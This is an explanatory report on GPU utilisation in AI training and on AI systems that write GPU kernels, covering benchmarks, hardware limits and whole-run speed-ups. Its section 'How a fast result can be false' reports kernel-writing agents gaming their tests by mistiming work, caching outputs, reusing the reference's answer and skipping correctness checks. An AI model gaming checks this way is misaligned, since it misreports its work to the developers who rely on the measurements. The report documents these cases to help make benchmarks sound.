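The numerator varies as well. Counting six FLOP per active parameter for each token leaves out the attention scores, whose number grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion* adds 12 × layers × heads × head dimension × text length per token to account for them. For its test model, which has about 8 billion parameters, this term is 22% of all FLOP at 8,192 tokens and would be 82% at 131,072. Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7% and 7.7% while Reflection was training it on long texts. Some of that fall is probably due to leaving out the attention scores, since Reflection counts only six FLOP per active parameter.

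### The ceiling, and what keeps runs below it

If the model's arithmetic and number format stay the same, a run at utilisation u can become at most 1/u times as fast on the same chips, which is 1.8 times at 55%, 2.5 times at 40% and 5 times at 20%. Each added percentage point gives a smaller speedup as utilisation rises, so ten more points make a run 50% faster at 20% utilisation but only 20% faster at 50%. Reaching 100% is not realistic. If a whole run could reach 75%, as a good attention kernel can, a run now at 40% would become 1.9 times as fast rather than 2.5.

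Much of the loss occurs because large models don't fit in one chip's memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training takes about eight bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their adjustments and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Llama 3 405B would therefore need 3.2 TB, or at least 41 H100s, before storing any intermediate results. The developer has to split the model between chips, which then have to exchange data.

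Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways of dividing the work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their proposed adjustments once per training step.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix. They exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over the fastest connections.
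- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next.
- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and every token's data has to travel to the right chips and back.

Large runs combine several of these. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips.

Pipelines leave chips idle at both ends of a training step. The last chip can't start until the first piece of work has passed through all the others, and it finishes early because the backward pass runs from the last chip to the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the idle share as (P − 1)/(P + M − 1), for P stages and M pieces of work. Meta's run on 8,192 chips had 16 stages, and each copy of the model processed 32 texts per step. If each text is one piece, the idle share is 15/47, or 32%. If Meta had doubled the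 number of chips by doubling the number of copies, without making the total batch larger, each copy would have had 16 texts and the idle share would have been 15/31, or 48%. More elaborate schedules reduce both numbers, but adding chips still increases the idle share unless the batch grows too, and beyond a certain size, a bigger batch adds little to what the model learns per step.

In a mixture-of-experts model, sending data between chips can take longer than the arithmetic done on it. *LatentMoE* (2026) considers one such model, Qwen3-235B, on NVIDIA's GB200, where each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others. A token's data is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Sending it to an expert in 16-bit format and returning the result moves 16 KB, which takes about 18 nanoseconds. The expert multiplies the vector by three 4,096 × 1,536 matrices, which is 38 million FLOP. This takes 15 nanoseconds at the GB200's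 BF16 peak and 4 nanoseconds at its 4-bit peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s. Faster arithmetic therefore helps here only if the software sends fewer bytes or gives the chip other work during the transfer.

All the chips in a run normally have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one slow chip or connection delays the rest. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in training, cites a finding that competing background tasks and network faults can slow training by about 35% on average. Failures stop training altogether, and the same paper gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's training job on 16,000. After each failure, the developer replaces the faulty part, reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since it was saved. If this took 20 minutes after every 2.7 hours of running, it would take up 11%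 of the schedule. Reported utilisation figures often leave out these losses. Beam's 21% is for steady running, and Reflection's figure falls to 18% once it includes the slow period after restarts.

Chips cannot sustain some of their advertised speed for long. The advertised peak assumes a fixed clock speed, but a chip whose tensor cores are all busy may slow its clock to stay within its power limit, which is 700 watts for Meta's H100s. Better kernels cannot recover this lost speed by keeping the chip busier, though they may use less energy for each result.

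Chips also sit idle between runs. In spring 2026, The Information reported from an internal memo that xAI had an MFU of about 11% with around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. It attributed low utilisation in training partly to researchers using many chips at once and then few while they study the results. A researcher at a rival told the publication that 11% was "appallingly low", but that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. If the memo averaged over the whole fleet, its figure isn't comparable with those in the table, which describe single runs. Better scheduling, rather than better kernels, would reduce the idle time between runs.

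### How far away are the physical limits?

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 500 times Llama 3's total, could finish within three months while using its chips efficiently. This assumes current hardware and methods and a model without mixture-of-experts layers. A larger run would have to spread each step over more chips, so each chip would get smaller matrices. Halving the dimensions of the matrices being multiplied cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic only by a factor of four, so once the matrices are small enough, the traffic takes longer than the arithmetic.

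Developers could continue past that point at lower utilisation until about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, where communication delays make a three-month run impossible however many chips they add. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers, and the chips must exchange results at least four times per layer in each step. If an exchange takes 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on around 7 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for nearly 400 trillion parameters.

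Both limits depend on how fast the batch can grow with the model. Under a more optimistic estimate of that growth, Epoch AI's efficient range extends to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Either way, today's runs are far below the point where data movement makes low utilisation unavoidable for an ordinary dense model. A run like Llama 3's loses 60% of its capacity to more ordinary causes, and engineering could reduce some of them. This conclusion is less secure for mixture-of-experts models, which communicate more for each FLOP.

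### Fu and Dettmers on the remaining headroom

In December 2025, two specialists in efficient AI published opposing essays on how much progress computing hardware still allows. Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argued that GPU progress is running out. Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, replied with "Yes, AGI Can Happen" (described as a response to Dettmers in Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do everything humans can, but the dispute about chips doesn't depend on it.

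Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data across a chip, so memory takes up a growing share of the area. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more FLOP/s, but its memory could not supply data fast enough. He believes GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, improvement has come from features that can be added only once, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory and 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. Below 4 bits, he expects any further gain to be a trade-off between speed and memory. He thinks there is still useful work to do on connecting chips within a rack or data centre, but expects those improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

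Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's argument that developers are far from fully using the chips they have. He estimates that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reach about 20% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), and that inference is often in single digits. He expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from 4-bit training. He also argues that the models of late 2025 were built on older hardware, so they are weak evidence of what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips will produce.

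His training figure is right if utilisation is measured against the 8-bit peak, where the two H100 calculations above give 20% and 19%. Against the 16-bit peak, the same runs reach 37–39%, similar to Llama 3. Using the 8-bit peak raises the ceiling on the speedup from about 2.6 times to 5. The larger figure is fairer for hardware that can do 8-bit work, but it assumes that the whole model can run in 8 bits. If a fifth of the FLOP had to stay in 16-bit, the H100's combined peak would be about 1,650 TFLOP/s, and Behemoth's ceiling would be 4.2 times.

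The roofline allows high utilisation in training, because the matrices are large and the chip uses each number many times, but not in most text generation. As the previous section showed, memory bandwidth limits a model serving one user on an H100 to 0.3% of peak. A service at 5% utilisation with about 15 users per batch may already be reading memory as fast as the chip can. If so, a better kernel with the same batch and number format would gain nothing, even though the formula 1/u suggests a possible gain of 20 times.

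Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to assemble large enough batches. Qwen3-235B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so each expert processes on average one sixteenth of the batch. An expert's matrices become compute-bound on a GB200 in BF16 at about 430 tokens, which requires a whole batch of about 7,000. Few services have that many users generating text at the same moment on one copy of a model. Fu's single-digit figures are therefore plausible, but much of the gap arises because the chip does too little computation for each byte it reads from memory. Larger batches, smaller number formats and methods that check several tokens per pass can all help. Beam supports the last of these with a 1.93-billion-parameter drafting model, which proposes several tokens for the main model to check together.

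Four-bit arithmetic does make training and inference faster. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* claims 1.9 times the speed of 8-bit training for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.0 times the peak throughput in inference, though these are the chip maker's own figures. The gains come from raising the chip's peak speed rather than from using idle capacity. A B300's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, so a 1.9-fold speed-up would lower utilisation by more than a third. Dettmers also lists four-bit arithmetic among the features that can be added only once.

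Dettmers's claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" is about performance per cost, and it would be too strong as a claim about speed alone. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.44 years. From the H100 to the B200, BF16 peak rose 2.3-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold, without using a smaller number format. But the same paper finds that the gains have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Its memory figures also support him, since memory size and bandwidth took at least 3.32 years to double. At those rates, 16-bit arithmetic gets 11 times faster in five years, while memory bandwidth grows less than 3-fold. The B300 also fits his claim, since its BF16 and 8-bit peaks are the same as the B200's and only its 4-bit peak is higher, by half.

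Dettmers is mostly concerned with peak FLOP/s per dollar and Fu with utilisation. These are separate factors in the training product, so GPU progress could stall while current chips remain half idle. They disagree about how much of the idle time is recoverable. If memory and communication cause most of it, as Dettmers's argument implies, then low utilisation reflects the hardware's limits, and Fu's headroom is smaller than 1/u. For training, the evidence favours Fu up to a point. NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 reached 1,233 TFLOP/s per chip on the GB300, against about 470 for Beam on B300s. Part of that difference comes from the models, and part from NVIDIA forcing tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which a real run can't count on. Still, a 2.6-fold difference between two large mixture-of-experts models on the same generation of chip suggests that a developer at 21% utilisation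 could recover a good deal.

### Has utilisation stayed constant?

From 2019 to 2025, the training runs in the table stayed between 30% and 55% of the 16-bit peak, although kernels improved greatly over those years. One explanation is that larger clusters add communication and new chips make old kernels inefficient, so engineers have to keep optimising just to maintain the same utilisation.

There is good evidence that both larger clusters and newer chips make capacity harder to use. The single V100 of 2019 did not have to coordinate with other chips, while Behemoth's run had to coordinate 32,000. *FlashAttention-2* reached roughly half the share of peak on the H100 that it reached on the older A100. Low-precision training has the same problem with new chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core* explains that Blackwell chips have an instruction for 8-bit multiplication with block scaling, which the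 H100 lacks. Even within the Blackwell generation, data-centre and workstation chips need different matrix instructions. In Epoch AI's model, the H100's largest efficient run is smaller than the A100's because its memory and connections did not speed up as much as its arithmetic.

Inference software has to be re-optimised more often, because new models bring new layers and number formats. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the model's original mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters was not usable on AMD's MI355X, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, who had to test a fully 8-bit version instead. The main serving programs supported the original on NVIDIA chips from the first day. SemiAnalysis' tracker page *Model FLOPs utilization* records that 31 sets of software changes then raised the MI355X's throughput 110-fold in 26 days, from about 20 tokens per second per GPU. Most of this gain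 came from bringing a barely working system up to a normal standard, and a switch to 4-bit parameters contributed, so it does not represent 110 times the effective compute of a well-run service.

But newer chips don't always lower utilisation. In NVIDIA's own DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, which used a fully optimised program, the GB200 reached 1,048 TFLOP/s, or 42% of its 16-bit peak of 2,500, compared with 37% for the H100. Reflection reached only 21% of the B300's peak. That is 10–25% more FLOP/s per chip than Meta got from an H100 in 2024, although the B300's peak is 2.3 times as high. Meta had a similar result when it moved to 8-bit arithmetic for Behemoth, which ran at 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, within the 380–430 that Llama 3 had reached in 16-bit. In both cases the newer model is a mixture-of-experts model and the older one isn't, so the cause may be the architecture more than the chip or the size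 of the cluster. Developers accept lower utilisation from mixture-of-experts models because these models need far fewer FLOP per token.

"Roughly constant" is therefore a fair description of utilisation in large 16-bit runs up to 2024. It describes later runs less well, as developers changed precision, architecture and chips together. Kernel work still mattered, because without new kernels utilisation would have fallen with each chip generation, and developers would have received less of the extra speed they paid for. But the record rules out treating past kernel speed-ups as a trend that multiplies effective compute year after year. Even a rise in utilisation from 30% to 55% is less than a doubling, whereas the B200's 16-bit peak is seven times the A100's.

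## Can AI systems write faster kernels than experts?

Every new chip and every new kind of model layer needs new kernels, and few people can write them well, so several companies and universities have built AI systems to do it. The kernels these systems write often run faster than ordinary research code. They less often beat libraries tuned by experts, and when they do, it is mostly on newer operations that experts have had little time to work on.

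Kernels suit automated search because a program can check both their correctness and their speed. *KernelBench*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab introducing a benchmark of the same name, describes a program that runs each kernel on random inputs, compares the outputs with those of a slow version known to be correct, and times both. A developer can therefore ask a model for hundreds of kernels and keep the fastest correct one. When the lab earlier tried this approach on software bugs, making 250 attempts per problem instead of one raised a model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%.

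### The search loop

Most systems work in rounds. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, describe the loop they used at Baidu for a kernel-writing contest:

1. A profiler, which records what the chip does while it runs a kernel, shows what is slowing down the current best version.
2. The model chooses one remedy and writes several new versions.
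3. A test program compiles each version and discards those that fail.
4. It runs the rest on test inputs and compares their outputs with the reference.
5. It times the correct ones on a few typical input sizes, then times the most promising one on all of them.
6. If that version is faster overall, it becomes the new best. Otherwise the system records the failure, so that later rounds don't repeat it.

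The profiler matters because a running time alone does not show the model what to change. In PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which has a similar loop, the profiler reports how much memory bandwidth the kernel used, how often its data was already in the cache, and why its warps were waiting.

Without that kind of feedback, revision mostly fixes errors. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed one system over three rounds. The share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 18% to 31%, while the average speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. The average fell because the newly repaired kernels were slower. After the first revision they averaged 1.16×, while those correct from the start still averaged 1.58×. One kernel failed to compile in the first round, gave wrong answers in the second, and passed in the third at one thirteenth of PyTorch's speed. A compiler error points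 to a particular mistake, but a slow kernel may need a different tile size or memory layout, which small edits won't produce.

### KernelBench and METR's study

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a library that by default runs each operation as a separate kernel. In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, an AI system has to replace a piece of PyTorch code with something faster. The code is a single operation in 100 tasks, a short sequence of operations that a good kernel could fuse in another 100, and a whole network in the remaining 50.

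*KernelBench* (2025), the accompanying paper, scores a model by the share of tasks on which its kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speed-up above p) ÷ (all tasks)

With p = 1, the metric is the share of tasks on which the model beats PyTorch. At first, even the best models beat it on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

Some of the largest early speed-ups came from replacing wasteful reference code. One task multiplies a diagonal N × N matrix by an N × M matrix. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix, which is nearly all zeros, and performs N²M multiplications. Only NM are necessary, because each row of the second matrix is scaled by a single number. Several models found this shortcut, and their kernels ran more than 12 times as fast. The gain is real, but an experienced engineer would not have written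 the slow version.

In February 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, showed that the first results had understated the models' ability. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* removed 45 flawed tasks, added 14 harder ones based on recent models, and allowed most models 300 attempts per task. Each attempt started from the reference code or an earlier attempt, chosen according to its speed. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speed-up of 1.81×. Taking the best kernel from any model gave 2.01×, compared with 1.05× for the best kernels from the original study. METR attributes most of the improvement to better search and prompting.

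These averages are geometric means, so a 2× speed-up and a slowdown to 0.5× cancel out. METR counted every failed or slower kernel as 1×, because a user would keep the original code. The savings covered the cost of the search once the program had run for about 27 hours on an H100.

METR said that this did not amount to automating expert work. The reference code was plain PyTorch, every task ran on a single GPU, and nobody gave the same tasks to human engineers. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt *FlashAttention-2* to new constraints. METR estimates that leading developers spend around five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture, about 100,000 times the resources its agents used. The study is good evidence only that AI can cheaply speed up code that no expert has worked on.

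### How a fast result can be false

A search that rewards measured speed also rewards kernels that exploit flaws in the measurement. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran a kernel-writing agent on a new NVIDIA benchmark and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for exploiting the test.

Timing is the most obvious weak point. A GPU runs separately from the processor that instructs it, so a program can launch a kernel and carry on while the GPU is still working. If the timer doesn't wait for the GPU to finish, the recorded time is too short. A GPU can also take work from several queues, called streams, and a timer on one stream misses work on the others. METR discarded 17 solutions that used extra streams because it could not time them reliably. In a subtler case, Lin and colleagues found a program that recorded a sequence of kernel launches for later replay. The program produced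 the correct answer while making the recording, but the recording was empty, so the timer measured almost nothing.

Kernels that don't exploit flaws in the benchmark can be mistimed too. A chip changes its clock speed as it heats up, and data left in the cache by one run makes the next run faster. NVIDIA's benchmark therefore fixes the clock and clears the cache before each timed run. *The FM Agent* (2025), which uses a stricter version of KernelBench, increases the warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and the timed runs from 10 to 128.

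Cached outputs are another problem. Timing tests repeat the same calculation many times, so a program can store its first answer and return copies after that. Some submissions to NVIDIA's benchmark recognised repeated inputs by their memory address, so the test program now moves the data before every run. A kernel can also return the right answer without ever calculating it. METR found one implausibly fast solution whose output was probably placed in memory that still held the reference program's answer.

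A similar flaw undid the best-known early claim. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent whose kernels it said were 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the kernels and found that one with a huge claimed speed-up was slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited the way the test code handled memory, which let kernels skip the correctness check, and revised its claims. Later that year Sakana's researchers published robust-kbench, a version of the benchmark with stricter tests.

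Loose error tolerances let incorrect kernels pass. KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR removed tasks whose outputs all fall in this range. A loose tolerance can also hide a switch to lower precision. *The FM Agent* reduces the tolerance to 0.0001.

Fixed inputs allow shortcuts that work only in the test. KernelBench draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, and one task is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so leaves these inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned it untouched, for a measured speed-up of 374×. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught such kernels by also testing them on inputs multiplied by −1, 3 and 0.01. It did not vary the input sizes, because writing a kernel for one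 known size is a legitimate technique.

Even careful tests can miss rare errors. One of the Baidu kernels, which selects the tokens that a model should attend to, passed a test with three random trials per input size. More trials later showed that it sometimes chose the wrong tokens when scores were nearly equal. Shui and colleagues prepared a more cautious version as a fallback, but they report the original's speed. A developer who adopts an AI-written kernel therefore has to test it for much longer than it was tested during the search.

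### The choice of baseline

*KernelBench-Verified* also made the baseline fairer. KernelBench's tasks use 32-bit numbers, and PyTorch normally multiplies 32-bit matrices without the tensor cores. One line of code makes PyTorch round the inputs to a shorter format, TF32, and use the tensor cores, which can be up to eight times as fast. A kernel that made only this change would look like a large improvement over the old baseline.

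GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested, averaging 1.43× under the old rules and 0.88× under the new ones. The cause of the drop depended on the task. For single operations, hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. For short sequences of operations, the baseline alone lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both among the models tested, then examined the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and the researchers confirmed only four as cheats. Most of the remaining wins are probably genuine, although judges from outside the test would have been more convincing.

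GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88× against the new baseline but beat it on 53% of tasks, and a developer can use those kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest. If one kernel runs at 2× and another at 0.4×, their geometric mean is 0.89×, but a developer who keeps PyTorch instead of the second gets 1.41×. METR's figure includes this choice and the 0.88× figure doesn't, so comparing them doesn't show that models got worse. GPT-5.5 also had only five independent tries per task and no feedback. In BF16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores anyway, it averaged 1.63× on short sequences.

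However, the baseline is still fairly weak because Zhang and colleagues did not use PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. They expect the compiler would have widened the gap on sequences and whole networks.

*KernelBenchX* reports similar results with more varied tasks and mostly weaker systems. Wang and colleagues tested five methods on 176 tasks. The median speed-up of the correct kernels was 1.0008×, and 47% of them were slower than PyTorch. That share ranged from 18% on one GPU to 76% on another, so a kernel that is faster than PyTorch on one GPU may be slower on another. None of the 30 attempts at quantisation, which converts numbers to formats with fewer bits, produced a correct kernel.

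One of the failures shows that fusion is hard for these systems because standard pieces of kernel code can give a wrong result when combined. The task was to exponentiate every number in a list and take the mean. The kernel loaded the numbers in fixed-size blocks and filled the empty places in the last block with zeros, which is normal practice for a sum. But it then exponentiated those zeros, and since e⁰ = 1, each one added 1 to the total.

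The Baidu results show how much the choice of baseline can inflate a reported speedup. Shui and colleagues compared the same kernels with the contest's PyTorch reference and with FlashInfer, a library of specialised inference kernels. Two of the five operations belong to a gated delta network, an alternative to attention that updates a fixed-size summary of the text. The last column shows results for a separate system that worked without human guidance.

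| Operation | Guided, over PyTorch | Guided, over FlashInfer | Autonomous, over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 217× | 29.7× | 14.5× |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 494× | 18.1× | 3.8× |
| Gated delta network, reading a prompt | 21,078× | 13.7× | 1.03× |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 8-bit | 64× | 1.6× | 0.27× |
| Gated delta network, generating text | 7,970× | 1.12× | 0.83× |

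In the bottom row, the PyTorch reference takes about 49 milliseconds, FlashInfer 0.0069 and the new kernel 0.0062. The new kernel is about 8,000 times as fast as the reference, but anyone already using FlashInfer would gain only 12%. Reference programs like this one exist to define the right answer, so there is little reason to make them fast.

### Distance from the hardware limit

A software baseline changes whenever someone improves the software, but the roofline, the fastest a given chip could run a given calculation, is fixed. NVIDIA's SOLAR program estimates this limit from PyTorch code. According to *SOLAR* (2026), KernelBench's PyTorch code is on average 4.3 times slower than the limit for single operations, 21.6 times for short sequences of operations and 54.6 times for whole networks. A kernel that doubled the speed of a typical whole network would still be about 27 times slower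 than the limit. Part of that gap probably can't be closed, because the limit assumes near-perfect fusion of the whole program.

SOL-ExecBench uses these limits for scoring. It has 235 problems from 124 recent AI models, all for the B200, and some use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The score depends on three running times, where T is the new kernel's, B is the baseline's and L is the limit:

score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

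A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 has closed half the gap and scores 0.67. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the limit (r = 0.10), which is a good reason to distrust such speed-ups as a measure of skill.

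An AI agent wrote the benchmark's baselines using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The baselines are faster than the benchmark's PyTorch references, but beating them does not show that a system can beat an expert.

Two companies have published claims about how well their own AI systems write kernels. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, wrote *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) with NVIDIA staff. The post claims an average speed-up of 1.38× after three weeks of search on 27 B200s, with faster kernels than the baseline on 149 of 235 problems. The median score was 0.56, so the typical kernel closed only about a fifth of the gap to the limit. A month later, *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026), from the Israeli start-up doubleAI, claimed a speed-up of 2.24× and a win on 90% of problems after a single day. doubleAI's result looks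 considerably better, but the two durations measure only elapsed time, and whichever system used more chips or model calls had an advantage.

### Comparisons with expert code

Cursor also compared two of its kernels with expert work. Its matrix multiplication kernel reached 86% of the speed of cuBLAS overall, but was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS at small batch sizes. Its attention kernel for reading prompts ran 1.84 times as fast as FlashInfer's and scored 0.97, close to the hardware limit.

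Independent tests on matrix multiplication and attention are less favourable. *PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write these kernels from scratch with the low-level instructions specific to the H100 and B200. Each model received a long technical guide, including scheduling advice that experts had checked for well-studied operations, and eight rounds of feedback. The baselines were the expert libraries cuBLAS, cuDNN and FlashInfer. On the B200, the best matrix multiplication kernel by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran at 1.012 times the speed of cuBLAS, effectively a tie, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.89 times. On the backward pass of attention, Gemini's best low-level kernel ran at 0.20 times the speed of the expert version, and its best Triton kernel at 0.51 times. No model matched the expert libraries consistently.

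One reason may be that models struggle to use a new chip's special instructions. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a correct backward pass in 92% of rounds on the B200, but only 10% of rounds produced one that was correct and used those instructions. Otherwise it used general-purpose code, which works on many chips but gives up much of the new one's speed. Public examples of B200 code are still rare, so models may improve as more of it enters their training data. The *PTXBench* scores are probably also below what the same models could achieve in a long search, because the tests allowed only eight rounds, compared with METR's 300 attempts.

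*FastKernels* (2026) applies the same principle more widely, using the kernels that ship with leading inference software as its baseline. It also tests kernels inside larger parts of a model, because a kernel's measured gain can change when it runs alongside others.

The strongest claim to have beaten expert code again comes from doubleAI. *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code* (Schweiger, 2026) reports that the company rewrote kernels in cuGraph, which NVIDIA's engineers had refined for a decade, and claimed an average speed-up of 3.6×. But cuGraph analyses networks of connected data and doesn't run AI models. A general library also has to handle inputs that a specialised kernel can ignore, which may explain some of the gain.

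The Baidu speedups are large for sparse attention and small for text generation with a gated delta network, where Shui and colleagues say the FlashInfer kernel was already strong. For prompt processing, most of the 13.7× speedup came from switching to a different algorithm designed for Blackwell, which suggests that FlashInfer's version was not yet well adapted to the chip. Together with the matrix multiplication results, this suggests that AI systems gain most where expert code is new or incomplete. Those gains are still valuable because a new model can contain dozens of operations, and no company has enough specialists to tune them all. Two such systems, Google's AlphaEvolve and Meta's KernelEvolve, are already used in production.

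It is less clear how much of this the AI systems can do alone. At Baidu, people built the test program, collected good reference kernels, and switched to another model or programming language when progress stopped. The autonomous system's kernels were 1.35 to 13 times slower than the guided ones, and two of the five were slower than FlashInfer. However, human guidance was not the only difference, because the autonomous system also used different search software and, for some operations, only ten iterations. SyFI (2026) reports the opposite result from the same contest, where a University of Washington team's fully autonomous entry placed first for gated delta networks and its human-assisted entry placed second.

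### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model a piece of code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model achieved an average speed-up of about 3×, and in April 2026 about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

Because the task stays the same, the rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models have become much better at optimising code. According to Anthropic's descriptions of the test, the code runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), so the test doesn't measure GPU kernel writing. The human figure is for what someone can do in a working day, and Anthropic gives no figure for what an expert could reach in a month, so the results don't show that the model is 13 times as good as a person.

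The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was, as it did for the PyTorch references. A large training run starts from code that engineers have already optimised, so its utilisation limits any further speed-up to far below 52×, however good the model that rewrites its kernels.

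## How much does a faster kernel speed up a whole training run or service?

A training run or a service spends its time on many operations, and a faster kernel shortens only its own. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If an operation takes a share f of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

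Here 1 − f is the time that the kernel doesn't affect, and f/s is the time the operation takes with the new kernel. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f). Speeding up an operation that takes 20% of the time can therefore make the whole run or service at most 1.25 times as fast.

| Share of running time | Kernel 1.25× as fast | 2× | 10× | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
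| 5% | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.04× | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.11× | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.22× | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

The law assumes that operations run one after another, but on a large cluster many of them overlap. In the earlier Qwen3-235B example, moving a token's data between chips took longer than the arithmetic, so if the software overlapped the two perfectly, a faster arithmetic kernel would save no time.

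### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google is one of the few developers to have published both a kernel speed-up and its effect on a whole training run. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to rewrite programs in a search loop like those in the previous section. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel originally took 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) = 5.3% of the training time. Because the 1% is rounded, the share could be from about 3% to 8%. At 5.3%, even a kernel that took no time would have made training only about 6% faster.

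The 23% seems to cover a single custom kernel, and most of Gemini's matrix products presumably run through other code. This could explain why the kernel's share of the time looks small even though matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. The kernel may also have taken more than 5% of the time if part of its work overlapped with something else.

AlphaEvolve rewrote the engineers' handwritten rule for picking a tile size for each input size, leaving the kernel's mathematics unchanged. Google collected the input sizes that the kernel's users actually ran, had AlphaEvolve optimise for half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The 23% is the average gain over the engineers' rule.

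AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, in a model that Google uses for inference on GPUs. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimised, and made the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster. Google gives no figure for the whole model. If attention took a fifth of the running time, a 32.5% faster kernel would speed up the whole model by about 5%.

Google's announcement also includes a gain of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, but this came from better job scheduling, not faster kernels. When a machine runs out of memory, it can't take another job, so any spare processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a better formula for deciding which machine gets each job. The formula is based on ordinary processors and memory, so the recovered capacity is not necessarily on AI chips.

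Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the efficiency gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. He also asked how much staff time and computing power AlphaEvolve's results had required.

Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That gain covers the whole run, so it may include changes other than faster kernels. A doubling suggests that the original code had much more room for improvement than Gemini's.

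### Larger gains at Meta

Meta's reported gains are much larger. *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that Meta's AI system of the same name raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an ads model, by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. The baseline was already optimised with PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. The system also raised an ads model's training throughput by more than 25% on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip.

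With Andromeda's throughput up 60%, each request needs 37.5% less chip time. By Amdahl's law, the operations that the new kernels replaced must have taken at least 37.5% of the original chip time, or 50% if the new kernels were four times as fast. The Gemini kernel accounted for about 5%.

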